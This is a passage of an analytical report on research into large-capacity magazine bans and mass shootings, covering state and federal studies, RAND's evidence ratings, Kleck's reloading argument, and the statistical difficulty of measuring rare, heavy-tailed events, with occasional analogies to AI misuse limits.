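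Klarevas and colleagues did not control for other gun laws, which Webster and colleagues call an important limitation. Rocque and colleagues list eight states that banned LCMs for both pistols and long guns in 2018. Six also banned assault weapons, and four required a permit to buy a gun. If permits prevent shootings, Klarevas and colleagues may have credited magazine bans with some of that benefit. The results from Webster and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also examined licensing and still found fewer shootings under LCM bans.

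From 1990 to 2017, states with and without bans had almost the same yearly rate of shootings that definitely did not involve an LCM, at 2.0 and 1.9 per billion residents respectively. The rate of shootings that did involve an LCM was 2.5 with a ban and 8.1 without one. If the states with bans were simply more peaceful, they should have had fewer shootings of both kinds. The bans, or something closely tied to them, therefore seem to have affected LCM shootings in particular.

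The same data contain weak evidence of substitution. After 2004, states with bans had four shootings without an LCM, or 3.7 per billion residents a year. States without bans also had four, but their larger population made the rate only 1.4. The type of magazine is unknown in seven more shootings in states without bans. If none of the seven involved an LCM, the rate in those states rises to 3.7, the same as in states with bans. If all seven did, shootings with smaller magazines were almost three times as common under a ban, as expected if some killers had switched to smaller magazines and still killed six people. Even then, the substitution was incomplete, because the total rate remained lower in states with bans.

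These comparisons all depend on very few events. From 2005 to 2017, the states with bans had eight high-fatality shootings, six of them in California. At the rate of the other states, they would have had about 14. Klarevas and colleagues warn that their method may have made the confidence intervals too narrow, because only eight jurisdictions regulated LCMs outside the federal ban.

However, comparisons between states may understate the effect of a national limit, because people can bring guns in from states with looser laws.

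Klarevas disclosed that he had also served as an expert for Colorado and California when they defended their magazine laws in court. The article lists every shooting, so critics can check the classifications.

### The federal ban of 1994–2004

A national ban reduces leakage but leaves no ban-free states for comparison. Lundberg therefore compared different periods within the United States, using the Violence Project's database of public mass shootings.

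The database has 55 shootings from before the ban (1966 to 1994), 34 from during it (1995 to 2004) and 95 from after it (2005 to 2022), or 1.9, 3.4 and 5.3 a year. Lundberg's argument rests on the trend, since the averages alone could suggest that the ban made matters worse. The five-year moving average, which replaces each year's count with the mean of five years, rose by 0.10 shootings a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 during it and rose by 0.20 afterwards.

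Lundberg extended these lines to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If the trend from before 1995 had continued through the ban, the country would have had about 5 more shootings by the end of 2004. If the ban had stayed in force and its downward trend had continued, there would have been up to 38 fewer shootings from 2005 to 2022.

The second estimate is much weaker than the first. A gap that widens by 0.26 shootings a year adds up to about 44 over 18 years, so most of the 38 comes from assuming that a ten-year trend would have lasted for another 18. Lundberg notes that the confidence intervals widen with distance from the ban. The estimate was 30 in an earlier version of the analysis, and the increase comes entirely from adding three more years of data.

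The statistics also look more precise than they are. Consecutive five-year averages share four of their five years, so the 53 data points contain much less information than 53 independent ones. The model explains 95% of the variation partly because averaging has smoothed the data. Lundberg's standard errors allow for uneven scatter but not for this overlap, so the p-values are probably too small.

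The only outside factor in the model is the national homicide rate. Lundberg acknowledges that gun sales and the media also changed. The internet, for example, made it easier for would-be killers to study earlier attacks and seek fame, and it kept growing after the ban ended.

The timing of the deadliest shootings does not fit well with the idea that the ban worked by gradually shrinking the supply of large-capacity magazines (LCMs). The law exempted existing LCMs, so any effect through supply should have been weakest at first. But the list compiled by Klarevas and colleagues contains no high-fatality shootings between the start of the ban in September 1994 and April 1999. All 12 shootings under the ban came after that, and at least six of the shooters used LCMs. With so few events, this pattern could be due to chance.

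Lundberg's data on substitution are more favourable to the ban. Shootings with an assault weapon or an LCM became less frequent during the ban and more frequent outside it. Shootings with other guns stayed roughly flat throughout, whereas they should have risen during the ban if attackers had simply switched weapons.

Other studies of the federal ban reached different conclusions, partly because they asked different questions. Webster and colleagues review several of them:

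- Fox and Fridel (2016) found no link between the ban and the number of shootings with four or more deaths. They did not test whether it changed the number of people shot, which is where a limit on magazines should have its most direct effect.
- DiMaggio and colleagues (2019) found that mass shootings were 70% less likely during the ban. They included only the 51 shootings that appeared in all three of their databases, and controlled for nothing except a linear trend.
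- Gius (2015) used FBI data from 1982 to 2011 and found fewer deaths in mass shootings under federal and state bans.

Christopher Koper's evaluations found no effect on gun homicides overall, but Lundberg points out that public mass shootings make up less than 1% of them.

Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* covers 1974 to 2020 and finds no statistically detectable change in death rates after a series of gun laws that included limits on magazine capacity. Mass homicides and the deaths from them declined gradually over the whole period. A small effect could easily go undetected in data like these. The Canadian figures also show that a decline during a ban is not necessarily caused by the ban.

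### Separating magazine limits from weapon bans

Lundberg states that national data cannot show which part of the federal law mattered, because the law banned LCMs and certain semi-automatic weapons at the same time.

State laws are only slightly more helpful. The Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* reports that every state that bans assault weapons also limits magazines. Only Colorado, Oregon and Vermont limit magazines alone, and their rules differ. Vermont, for instance, limits long guns to 10 rounds and handguns to 15. In the data Klarevas and colleagues collected, none of the three had a high-fatality shooting under its own magazine ban, so they provide almost no evidence about severity.

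California was briefly in the reverse position, with an assault weapons ban from 1989 but no LCM restrictions until the federal ban in 1994. It had three high-fatality shootings from 1990 to 1993, and the attackers used LCMs in two of them. Under the state's own magazine ban after 2004, attackers used LCMs in three of six such shootings. Nine shootings are too few to support a firm conclusion.

There are still reasons to think the magazine limits mattered more. An assault-weapon ban applies to guns with particular features, whereas a magazine limit also covers ordinary semi-automatic pistols. *Impact of Firearm Surveillance on Gun Control Policy*, an earlier version of Lundberg's study, cites figures showing that 67% of attackers in shootings with six or more victims used LCMs, while 26% used assault weapons. The state-level results fit this explanation, since Siegel's and Webster's teams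 both found a benefit from magazine bans and none from assault-weapon bans.

But when most states with one law also have the other, a regression has to rely on the few exceptions and on differences in when each law began, and it can easily attribute one law's effect to the other. An AI provider would create the same problem if it lowered its quotas in the same week that it introduced identity checks, because nobody could tell from a later fall in misuse which of the two had worked.

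### RAND's ratings

RAND spent a decade reviewing gun-policy research and rating the strength of the evidence for each type of law. In the first edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), it used a five-step scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No studies | No study met RAND's standards |
| Inconclusive | Comparable studies disagreed, or a single study found only uncertain or suggestive effects |
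| Limited | At least one study without serious flaws found a significant effect, even if others found only uncertain or suggestive ones |
| Moderate | Two or more studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no equally strong study contradicted them |
| Supportive | At least three studies, using at least two independent data sets, found suggestive or significant effects in the same direction, or a rigorous experiment found one |

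RAND excluded studies that only compared states at a single point in time. Its ratings measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so a law with "limited" evidence may have a large effect or none. The ratings are also relative to other gun research, and RAND notes that even the evidence with its top rating is far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

In 2018, RAND rated the evidence on mass shootings inconclusive for every law it could assess. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports that RAND raised its rating for magazine bans to "limited" in January 2023. At the time, RAND's Rosanna Smart said in *Governing* that no other policy had even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings.

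The fifth and final edition, published on January 29, 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). It kept the rating for magazine bans, which NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) quotes as "limited evidence that bans on high-capacity magazines reduce mass shootings and fatalities." The evidence on assault-weapon bans remained inconclusive. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that there is now also limited evidence that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun reduce mass shootings.

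The full headline of the NRA-ILA article refers to a "Lack of Evidence in Deterring Violent Crime", which is fair about ordinary violent crime but not about mass shootings. RAND found the evidence inconclusive on whether magazine bans affect homicides in general. Most homicides involve few shots, so a ten-round limit was unlikely to change the total much.

RAND's rating adds less to the four studies than it may seem to, because it rests on just two studies, those by Klarevas and Webster, according to a RAND passage quoted by a reader of Robert Reich's newsletter. RAND treated Klarevas's results for state bans and all mass shootings as suggestive, which is consistent with the wide intervals above. More studies may not settle the matter soon. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that researchers have only 50 states to compare, that mass shootings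 are rare, and that the shortage of data is worst for estimating the combined effects of several laws.

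## What happens in individual shootings: reloading and replacement weapons

Mass shootings are too rare for comparisons between states to settle whether magazine limits save lives. But records of individual attacks can show what happened when shooters had to reload. Gary Kleck, a criminologist at Florida State University, reviewed such records and concluded that reloading makes almost no difference.

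### Kleck's argument

Kleck (2016), in *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings*, used news accounts of 23 American shootings from 1994 to 2013. In each one the shooter used an LCM, and more than six people died or suffered wounds. Kleck chose that cut-off because a traditional revolver holds six rounds, so it would be almost impossible to shoot a seventh person with one without reloading. He later restated the argument as an expert witness for opponents of California's gun laws, in *Declaration of Gary Kleck* (2017), and *Expert Witness Rebuttal Report of Gary Kleck* (2023). It has five steps:

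1. Magazine size hardly matters in ordinary gun crime, because criminals rarely fire many shots. In Jersey City, attackers fired more than ten rounds in only about 3% of the crimes in which they fired a handgun. Any benefit must therefore come from mass shootings.
2. Few mass shooters use LCMs.
3. Those who do could manage without them. All 23 shooters had several magazines, and at least 17 also had several guns.
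4. Changing a magazine takes two to four seconds, and bystanders almost never use that chance to tackle the shooter. Kleck found one possible case in 20 years.
5. Most shooters fire so slowly that a reload fits between two shots, which means that reloading gives people no extra time to escape. In 21 shootings with usable figures, only three shooters averaged less than two seconds per shot, and only six averaged less than four. (Kleck's declarations also give the number of shootings as 25.)

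Attacks with large-capacity magazines still have higher death tolls. Kleck's paper suggests that this may be because the attackers have a stronger intention to harm many people, but it leaves the question open. The discussant of an earlier version at a criminology conference concluded in Gun Culture 2.0's *Gary Kleck on the effect of large capacity magazines* (2015) that the desire to shoot a lot of people causes the high tolls, and that the choice of magazine may only reflect that desire.

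Kleck's argument is well supported for ordinary gun crime, but the rest of it is more doubtful. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, cite a study of handgun attacks in one city, where incidents with more than ten shots produced almost 5% of the gunshot victims. Even a perfectly effective limit could hardly have spared more people than that.

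### How rare are large magazines?

The answer depends mostly on which shootings one counts. Louis Klarevas, who led the 2019 study of magazine bans, gave evidence on the other side of the California litigation. Klarevas (2023), in *Declaration of Louis Klarevas*, identified 94 shootings with six or more deaths between 1990 and 2022. The shooter used an LCM in 62 of them and did not in 18, and the magazine is unknown in the other 14. (Both men were paid experts, Kleck at $400 an hour and Klarevas at $480.)

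| Shootings counted | Period | Share with an LCM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass shootings, broadly defined | 1994–2013 | Less than a third of 1% | Kleck's 2016 paper |
| More than six people shot | 1994–2013 | 24% (21 of 88) | Gun Culture 2.0, on the earlier version |
| Four or more killed | 2014–2022 | 14% (29 of 201) | Kleck's 2023 report |
| Six or more killed | 1990–2022 | 66% to 81% (62 to 76 of 94) | Klarevas |

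If 23 cases are less than a third of 1% of the mass shootings in Kleck's 2016 paper, the total must be about 7,000 or more, and most of those shootings cannot have had many victims.

Missing information also lowers Kleck's figures. He took the 29 cases from a list kept by the Violence Policy Center, an advocacy group that supports LCM bans, reasoning that such a group would try hard to find every case. But the group warns in *Large capacity ammunition magazines* (2026) that its list is probably a significant undercount. Even after high-profile shootings, officials and news reports often don't give the magazine size, so a motivated group can still miss cases. Kleck's percentage treats every shooting with an unreported magazine size as one without an LCM. The range in the bottom row of the table allows for either possibility.

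LCMs are therefore rare in mass shootings overall but common in the deadliest ones, where supporters of the limits expect most of the benefit.

### Pauses and escapes

Kleck finds one possible case of bystanders tackling a gunman during a reload, the 2011 attack on Representative Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. He notes that a spring in one of the gunman's magazines had broken, so the gunman may have been struggling with a jam when he was tackled. Because magazines of any size can jam, Kleck concludes that the case adds little to the argument about capacity. That conclusion seems too quick. If the broken magazine was the replacement, a smaller first magazine would have made the gunman reload sooner, and he would have fired fewer rounds before the reload failed.

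Tackles are also a poor measure of how much a pause helps, because people can use the pause to run. At Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, a six-year-old boy shouted at his classmates to run while the gunman reloaded, and the gunman then shot him. His mother learned this from investigators and recounted it in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sandy Hook boy urged others to run* (2013).

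At Newtown, six children escaped from the gunman. Some of their statements suggested that his rifle had stopped firing, perhaps because he dropped a magazine, but the statements did not fully agree, and some children may have fled while he was shooting others. A reload may therefore have saved some of them without anyone tackling the shooter, but this is hard to establish afterwards, even with survivors to ask. Kleck relied mainly on news accounts. Reporters will usually mention a bystander who wrestled a gunman to the ground, but they are much less likely to work out what the gunman was doing when each survivor ran.

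The boy's warning also counts against Kleck's claim that bystanders would be unlikely to notice a reload. Kleck bases that claim on average rates of fire, which can conceal faster bursts. A gunman who fires 60 rounds in five minutes averages one every five seconds, but he might fire them in two 30-second bursts of 30 rounds each and spend the other four minutes walking between rooms. He could fire each burst without reloading if he had 30-round magazines, but with 10-round magazines he would have to reload twice during each burst, when the most people are in front of him.

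In some attacks, the rate of fire is high even when averaged over the whole attack. The Dayton gunman described earlier did all his shooting in 32 seconds. Three reloads of two to four seconds each would have taken up 6 to 12 of those seconds.

A more basic difference between a reload and other gaps between shots is that a shooter with an empty gun can't fire at anyone who moves, even if a pause with a loaded gun lasts the same four seconds. A second loaded gun removes this difference, and most of Kleck's 23 shooters had one. It is unknown whether they would have switched guns as smoothly as they changed magazines.

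Kleck's choice of cases also makes interrupted reloads hard to find. All 23 shooters had LCMs, so they needed few reloads and gave bystanders few chances to intervene. An attack that bystanders stopped at the first reload of a 10-round magazine might well have had six or fewer victims, too few to qualify for the sample. We would therefore expect very few interrupted reloads in this sample even if magazine limits work.

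### Intent and equipment

Klarevas, who calls LCMs "force multipliers", reports in updated figures that high-fatality shootings averaged 11.5 deaths with an LCM and 7.3 without. Among shootings where the magazine is known, the shooter had an LCM in 78% of those with six or more deaths, 94% of those with more than ten, and 100% of those with more than fifteen.

The same pattern could appear if the magazines had no effect on the number of deaths. Suppose 100 determined attackers kill 12 people each and 100 less determined ones kill seven each, whatever magazines they use. If 80 of the determined attackers and 20 of the others choose LCMs, attacks with LCMs will average 11 deaths and attacks without them eight, even though a ban would save nobody.

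Now suppose that determined attackers would kill only ten people if they had no LCM. The averages become 11 and 7.6, close to what they were before, but a ban that worked would save two lives in every attack by a determined shooter who would otherwise have used an LCM. We can't distinguish these two cases from average death tolls. Intent probably explains part of the gap, because people who plan a massacre choose their equipment for it. That doesn't make the equipment useless, since a determined killer may prefer a large magazine because it makes killing easier.

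Kleck is right only if several small magazines or a second gun work about as well as an LCM, and better records could test this. The most useful record would be a timeline of each attack that shows when each shot was fired (from video or audio), the capacity of every magazine, the start and end of each reload or jam, and when each person escaped or was hit.

Researchers could then compare how many people escaped during reloads with how many escaped during equally long pauses when the gun was loaded. If the numbers were similar, Kleck's case would be much stronger. They could also count the victims hit by the eleventh and later rounds from each magazine, which would give a rough upper bound on what a 10-round limit could directly prevent.

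To separate the effect of intent from that of equipment, researchers would have to compare attackers who prepared to a similar degree but used magazines of different capacities. The number of guns, the amount of ammunition and the months of planning could serve as rough measures of intent. This comparison is getting harder because large-capacity magazines were used in every high-fatality shooting from 2020 to 2022 for which Klarevas could identify the magazine.

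### Carrying more small magazines

An attacker who can't buy a new LCM can carry more small magazines, get an old LCM or use a different weapon. Kleck's argument depends mainly on attackers carrying extra magazines, which are roughly analogous to the account pool in AI misuse.

A 2019 attack in California helps show that extra magazines are an imperfect substitute for larger ones. According to Boston University's *Mass shootings* (2020), an opinion article, the gunman at the Gilroy Garlic Festival had a 75-round drum and five 40-round magazines, despite the state's ban on large magazines. He could have fired all 275 rounds with five magazine changes. With 10-round magazines, he would have needed 28 magazines and 27 changes. At two to four seconds per change, reloading would have taken 54 to 108 seconds instead of 10 to 20.

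More magazine changes also mean more chances to fumble. If each change had an independent 2% chance of going badly wrong (an invented figure), five changes would carry about a 10% chance of at least one serious mishap, and 27 changes about 42%. The difference is much smaller for someone who fires only 40 rounds, which takes three changes with 10-round magazines and none with a 40-round one.

Kleck argues that this kind of substitution favours attackers over defenders. A mass shooter plans ahead and can bring as many magazines as he can carry, while a crime victim usually has one gun and only the ammunition loaded in it. Kleck concedes that nobody knows how often people defending themselves fire more than ten rounds.

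### Magazines already in circulation

The federal ban exempted existing LCMs. Koper and colleagues cite an industry estimate that there were 25 million in 1995. Importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000, all made before the ban and therefore exempt. These imports averaged nearly 800,000 a year, or about 3% of the original stock, so the supply could shrink only if owners lost, broke or discarded magazines faster than that.

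The team then examined the guns used in crimes. Before the ban, guns with LCMs made up 14% to 26% of crime guns, while assault weapons made up about 2% in most studies. After the ban, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied. But in the four cities with data on magazines, criminals' use of other guns with LCMs held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, which offset the decline in assault weapons.

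Criminals were still using LCMs as much as before, which Koper and colleagues attributed mostly to the exempt stock and the imports. They therefore could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. They expected the ban's effects to appear gradually over several more years, and predicted that renewing it would have small effects at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

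This evidence comes mainly from ordinary gun crime. People who plan a massacre may be more likely to buy new equipment for it, so a ban on new sales would affect them sooner than it affected street criminals. This is conjecture, but it could reconcile Koper's results with studies that found fewer mass shootings during the ban.

Koper reported in *Criminology & Public Policy* in 2020 that criminals used high-capacity semi-automatic guns more often after the ban expired in 2004, in mass shootings and in other crimes. He estimated that magazine restrictions could reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11% to 15% and the number of people shot by about a quarter, and considered these figures likely upper bounds. They are far below the reductions that the state comparisons suggest. The increase in use after the ban expired is consistent with the ban having started to work, though these guns may also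 have become more popular for other reasons.

A new ban with the same exemption would start from a much larger stock of large magazines. Reader Supported News' *Docs Show How Gun Manufacturers Swamped the Market With Large-Capacity Magazines*, a repost of an investigation by The Trace and Rolling Stone, gives industry figures that peak at 37.4 million in 2018. That year's output exceeded the exempt stock of 1995.

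### Buying before the ban

A ban that exempts existing items also gives people a reason to buy early. In the second edition of its review, RAND found limited evidence that sales and prices of assault weapons and high-capacity magazines rise before a ban takes effect (*Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, 2020).

The 1994 ban is the best-documented example. *Impact of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999), an earlier study by members of Koper's team, found that before the ban took effect, speculators drove up the prices of the assault weapons it would cover and manufacturers increased production. Afterward, prices fell back to the levels of previous years, apparently because manufacturers had made enough extra guns to keep the exempt ones affordable. The prospect of the ban had therefore enlarged the stock of guns it exempted. Koper and colleagues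 warned that even a debate in Congress about extending the ban to new models would probably raise those models' prices and production.

Lawmakers can avoid this by giving less notice or by banning possession as well as sale. An early buyer gains little from a magazine that will soon be illegal to keep, if the state enforces the law.

In Massachusetts, an enforcement notice outlawed copies of banned rifles such as the AR-15. Clark (2022), in *Many firearm sellers and buyers do not comply with assault weapons bans*, reports that researchers at the University of California San Diego found that many sellers and buyers ignored the notice. The researchers thought enforcement would improve compliance.

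### Switching to other weapons

The federal ban let manufacturers make many assault weapons legal by removing features that had little to do with how they fired. Koper and colleagues found no clear decline in criminals' use of assault rifles, as opposed to assault pistols, partly because very similar rifles replaced the banned ones. Crimes with assault rifles were also few, which made any trend hard to see.

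Buyers may also switch to a different type of gun. In a survey experiment published by the Cato Institute, people chose between firearms at varying prices. When prices changed, many switched from semi-automatic rifles and shotguns to handguns, but few switched the other way. Research described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, predicts that a ban on assault weapons would increase demand for handguns. In that account, the average semi-automatic pistol costs $596 and the average rifle costs $821. These findings concern ordinary buyers, and someone planning a mass shooting may care much less about price.

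When attackers switch from rifles to handguns, this weakens an assault weapons ban more than a magazine limit, because the limit also covers pistols. To avoid a magazine limit by changing weapons, an attacker would need something that works without a magazine, such as a vehicle or a bomb. Databases of shootings leave out those attacks.

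## Measuring rare events with many victims

High-fatality mass shootings are so rare that chance alone can change the figures a great deal from one decade to the next. A law limiting magazine capacity could therefore save many lives without any study detecting the effect, and a law that does nothing can appear to work. The worst misuse of AI is probably rare too, so evaluations of limits on AI systems will run into the same statistical problems.

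### How many years of data a study needs

Klarevas and colleagues counted 69 high-fatality shootings in 28 years, or about 2.5 a year. Suppose a national law prevents 30% of them, cutting the rate to 1.75 a year, and a researcher compares equal numbers of years before and after the law. Researchers usually aim for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. With such a test, they would conclude that the law had an effect 5% of the time if it did nothing, and 80% of the time if it prevented 30% of the shootings.

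If shootings happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The number of years needed in each period is then roughly

T = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

- λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates before and after the law, here 2.5 and 1.75.
- λ₁ − λ₂ is the effect the researcher hopes to detect, 0.75 shootings a year. The formula squares it, so an effect half as large takes about four times as long to detect.
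- λ₁ + λ₂ measures the noise. It is the variance of the difference between one year's count before the law and one year's count after it.
- z₁ is 1.96, the number of standard errors that a difference must exceed to be significant at the 5% level.
- z₂ is 0.84, the extra margin that raises the power to 80%.

The result is 2.8² × 4.25 / 0.5625, or 59 years before the law and another 59 after it. *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) compares this kind of approximation with a stricter test, which guarantees the desired power but requires more data than necessary. The approximation requires less data and usually comes close to the desired power.

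| True fall in shootings | Years needed in each period | Shootings expected before the law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 596 | 1,490 |
| 20% | 141 | 353 |
| 30% | 59 | 148 |
| 50% | 19 | 47 |
| 70% | 8 | 21 |

The right-hand column is more useful because it applies to any kind of event. To detect a 30% fall, a researcher needs a baseline of about 148 events, whether they accumulate over 59 years or over a month.

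The federal ban lasted ten years. If it prevented 30% of high-fatality shootings, a comparison with the previous ten years had only about a 21% chance of finding a significant effect. Suppose there were 25 shootings before the ban and 18 during it, a 28% fall. The 95% confidence interval would run from a 61% fall to a 32% rise. Because that range includes zero, a reader might wrongly conclude that the ban had failed.

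Real shootings are also less regular than the Poisson model assumes. The list that Klarevas and colleagues published has no shootings in six of the 28 years and six shootings in 2015. The variance of the yearly counts is about 1.4 times their mean, partly because the rate rose over time. If that extra variation persisted, the researcher would need more than 80 years in each period instead of 59. RAND has warned that this variability makes it hard to detect even fairly strong effects on mass shootings.

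### How false or exaggerated effects appear

Four years without a shooting under the federal ban did not establish a stable new rate. The list has nine shootings from 1990 to 1993, none from 1995 to 1998, and eight from 1999 to 2002, when the ban was still in force. At the end of 1998, the ban would have looked very effective, because a split as lopsided as nine to zero would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

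Small studies also exaggerate real effects. If there were 25 shootings in the ten years before a ban, the count would have to fall to 12 or fewer in the next ten years, a drop of at least 52%, to be statistically significant. A ban that prevents 30% of shootings would therefore produce a significant result only if chance made the measured drop much larger than 30%. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see mainly exaggerated ones.

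More complicated models don't necessarily help. In *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) simulated laws with known effects and checked whether common statistical models could detect them. When the simulated law had no effect, several models still produced a statistically significant result about half the time, ten times the intended rate. The usual corrections to the standard errors often failed to fix this and sometimes made it worse.

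When the simulated law changed deaths by the equivalent of 1,000 a year nationwide, most of the same models detected the effect only about 10% of the time. A sound test with 10% power gives a significant result only when its estimate is at least about three times the size of the true effect, and some of the significant estimates will be in the wrong direction. These simulations covered all firearm deaths, which are far more common than deaths in mass shootings.

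The model that performed best related each year's deaths to the previous year's and had no separate baseline for each state. Klarevas and colleagues did use state baselines, along with one of the standard corrections. This is another reason to doubt that their intervals should be so narrow, though it doesn't show that their result is wrong, since they studied a different outcome. *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, a similar simulation study of opioid deaths, also favoured models that take the previous year into account.

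Timing can also create false effects. Legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whatever they do. Similarly, if an AI provider tightens its limits after a surge of fraud, fraud will probably fall even if the limits have no effect.

### What comparing many states adds

Comparing states helps mainly to account for changes that affect the whole country. If news coverage inspires more attacks everywhere in the year a state passes its law, the law would look harmful in a before-and-after comparison of that state alone. Comparing the state with others over the same years would account for the national rise.

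It helps much less with the shortage of events. Most of the 1,428 observations that Klarevas and colleagues used were zeros, because there were still only 69 shootings. The number of states with the law also matters. Terry Schell of RAND told Boise State Public Radio (2020) that researchers will never reliably detect the effect of a law that only a couple of states have. *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* (Schell, Smart and Morral, 2022) advises readers to treat a study of a single state's law as exploratory.

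Researchers can find more states with "the same" policy by grouping similar laws or adding them up into a score. RAND describes a study in which having about 27 more gun laws was associated with a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. But a score treats the laws as interchangeable, so it can't show which of them worked. It may also reflect a state's general willingness to regulate, which could coincide with other differences that affect violence.

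Guns also cross state borders. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy, 2025) cites a study in which an average of 33% of a state's traced crime guns came from other states. A comparison between states therefore measures only the effect a law has while neighbouring states lack it.

For example, suppose a magazine ban would prevent 30% of shootings if nobody could evade it, but a third of the attackers it would have stopped buy their magazines elsewhere. The observed fall is then 20%, and detecting it takes 141 years in each period instead of 59. Adding more states without the law to the comparison doesn't solve this, because those states are where the attackers get their magazines. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy conclude that existing methods can't show how much such studies underestimate the effect of a policy that everyone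 adopts.

### How casualty thresholds mix severity with incidence

Researchers' definitions of a mass shooting vary widely. Klarevas and colleagues note that some analyses include any shooting with two people wounded or killed, while others require seven gunshot victims. According to RAND, such differences lead to inconsistent estimates of how common mass shootings are and whether they are increasing. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) has started an annual series that uses the same definition each year, which makes the years comparable. But if a definition is based on casualties, a policy that changes the number of casualties can also change which shootings are counted.

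Suppose five shootings kill 6, 7, 8, 10 and 20 people, and a new law would have saved two lives in each. The tolls would then have been 4, 5, 6, 8 and 18, and a database that only includes shootings with six or more deaths would have three events instead of five.

| | Before the law | After, all shootings | After, counted shootings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Deaths | 51 | 41 | 32 |
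| Average deaths per shooting | 10.2 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

The law prevented no shootings but made each one less deadly. In the database, it seems to have prevented 40% of shootings and made the rest slightly deadlier. Counted deaths fall by 37%, while actual deaths fall by 20%.

The effect would be larger in the real data, because many shootings are close to the threshold. Of the 69 shootings that Klarevas and colleagues list, 22 killed exactly six people and another 15 killed seven. If each attack had killed one fewer person, the list would shrink to 47 shootings and the average death toll would rise from 10.1 to 11.0. If each had killed two fewer, 32 shootings would remain and the average would be 12.4.

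Klarevas and colleagues expected bans that save lives to lower their count in this way. The lower count still favours the bans, because fewer people died, but it gives little evidence of whether the bans deter attackers.

Researchers can check whether their results hold at other thresholds. *Income inequality and mass shootings in the United States* mainly counted shootings with three or more injuries, then repeated the analysis for those with four or more deaths and with two other databases. Ideally, researchers would define events by something the law can't easily change, such as an attacker opening fire on a crowd, but nobody records attacks with few or no victims as thoroughly as massacres.

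### One attack can dominate the total

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on a music festival attended by about 22,000 people. According to the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's *LVMPD Criminal Investigative Report of the 1 October Mass Casualty Shooting* (2018), 58 people died and about 869 were physically injured. The police could confirm about 413 of the injuries as gunshot or shrapnel wounds. The 58 deaths were 59% of all deaths in high-fatality shootings in 2017 and 8% of those from 1990 through 2017.

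Mass shootings have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most are close to the minimum size and a few are many times larger. In the list, the six deadliest of the 69 shootings account for 31% of the deaths. The average describes neither the typical event nor the worst one, and a single new event can change it noticeably. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) makes this point about power laws, a family of especially heavy-tailed distributions.

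Nevada had no magazine ban in 2017. The table below shows how the 2005–2017 comparison between states would change if the same attack had happened in California, which had a ban.

| 2005–2017 | No ban, actual | Ban, actual | No ban, attack moved | Ban, attack moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings per billion residents per year | 13.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Deaths per billion residents per year | 150.6 | 69.2 | 131.0 | 122.7 |
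| Deaths per shooting | 11.4 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 14.8 |

Moving one attack almost eliminates the difference in death rates and makes shootings under a ban look much deadlier than the others, while the number of shootings barely changes. The comparison of deaths therefore depends heavily on one man's choice of city. The location may still have mattered, since a ban might have made the attack harder to equip.

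### Statistical remedies and what they cost

Count models deal with the irregular timing of events. The negative binomial model, which several of the magazine studies used, lets the variance exceed the mean:

variance = μ + kμ²

where μ is the expected count and k measures how much the events cluster. If k is zero, this is the Poisson model. The cost is that researchers have to estimate k from the same few events, and a more honest allowance for noise makes real effects harder to detect.

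Leaving out one event at a time shows whether a result depends on a single attack. A researcher repeats the analysis 69 times, omitting a different shooting each time, and reports the range of results. This takes little work, and every study of rare events should probably do it. But if the estimate changes a lot without the Las Vegas shooting, the researcher still doesn't know which estimate to believe.

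Extreme-value methods ignore ordinary events and fit a curve to the largest ones. The standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the share of large events that are no bigger than y is

F(y) = 1 − (1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here μ is the size at which the tail begins (not the μ in the count model), σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is above 0.5, the variance is infinite, so averages converge very slowly. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event.

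The results can depend almost entirely on μ. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), asked how likely an attack as deadly as September 11, 2001 had been over about 40 years of terrorism. Their answers ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the shape of the tail, and they concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*", fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same data, leaving out September 11 itself:

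| Tail begins above | Attacks in the tail | Estimated ξ | Chance of an attack that deadly (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% (3.1% to 18.3%) |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% (0% to 7.1%) |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | About 0% (0% to 0.2%) |

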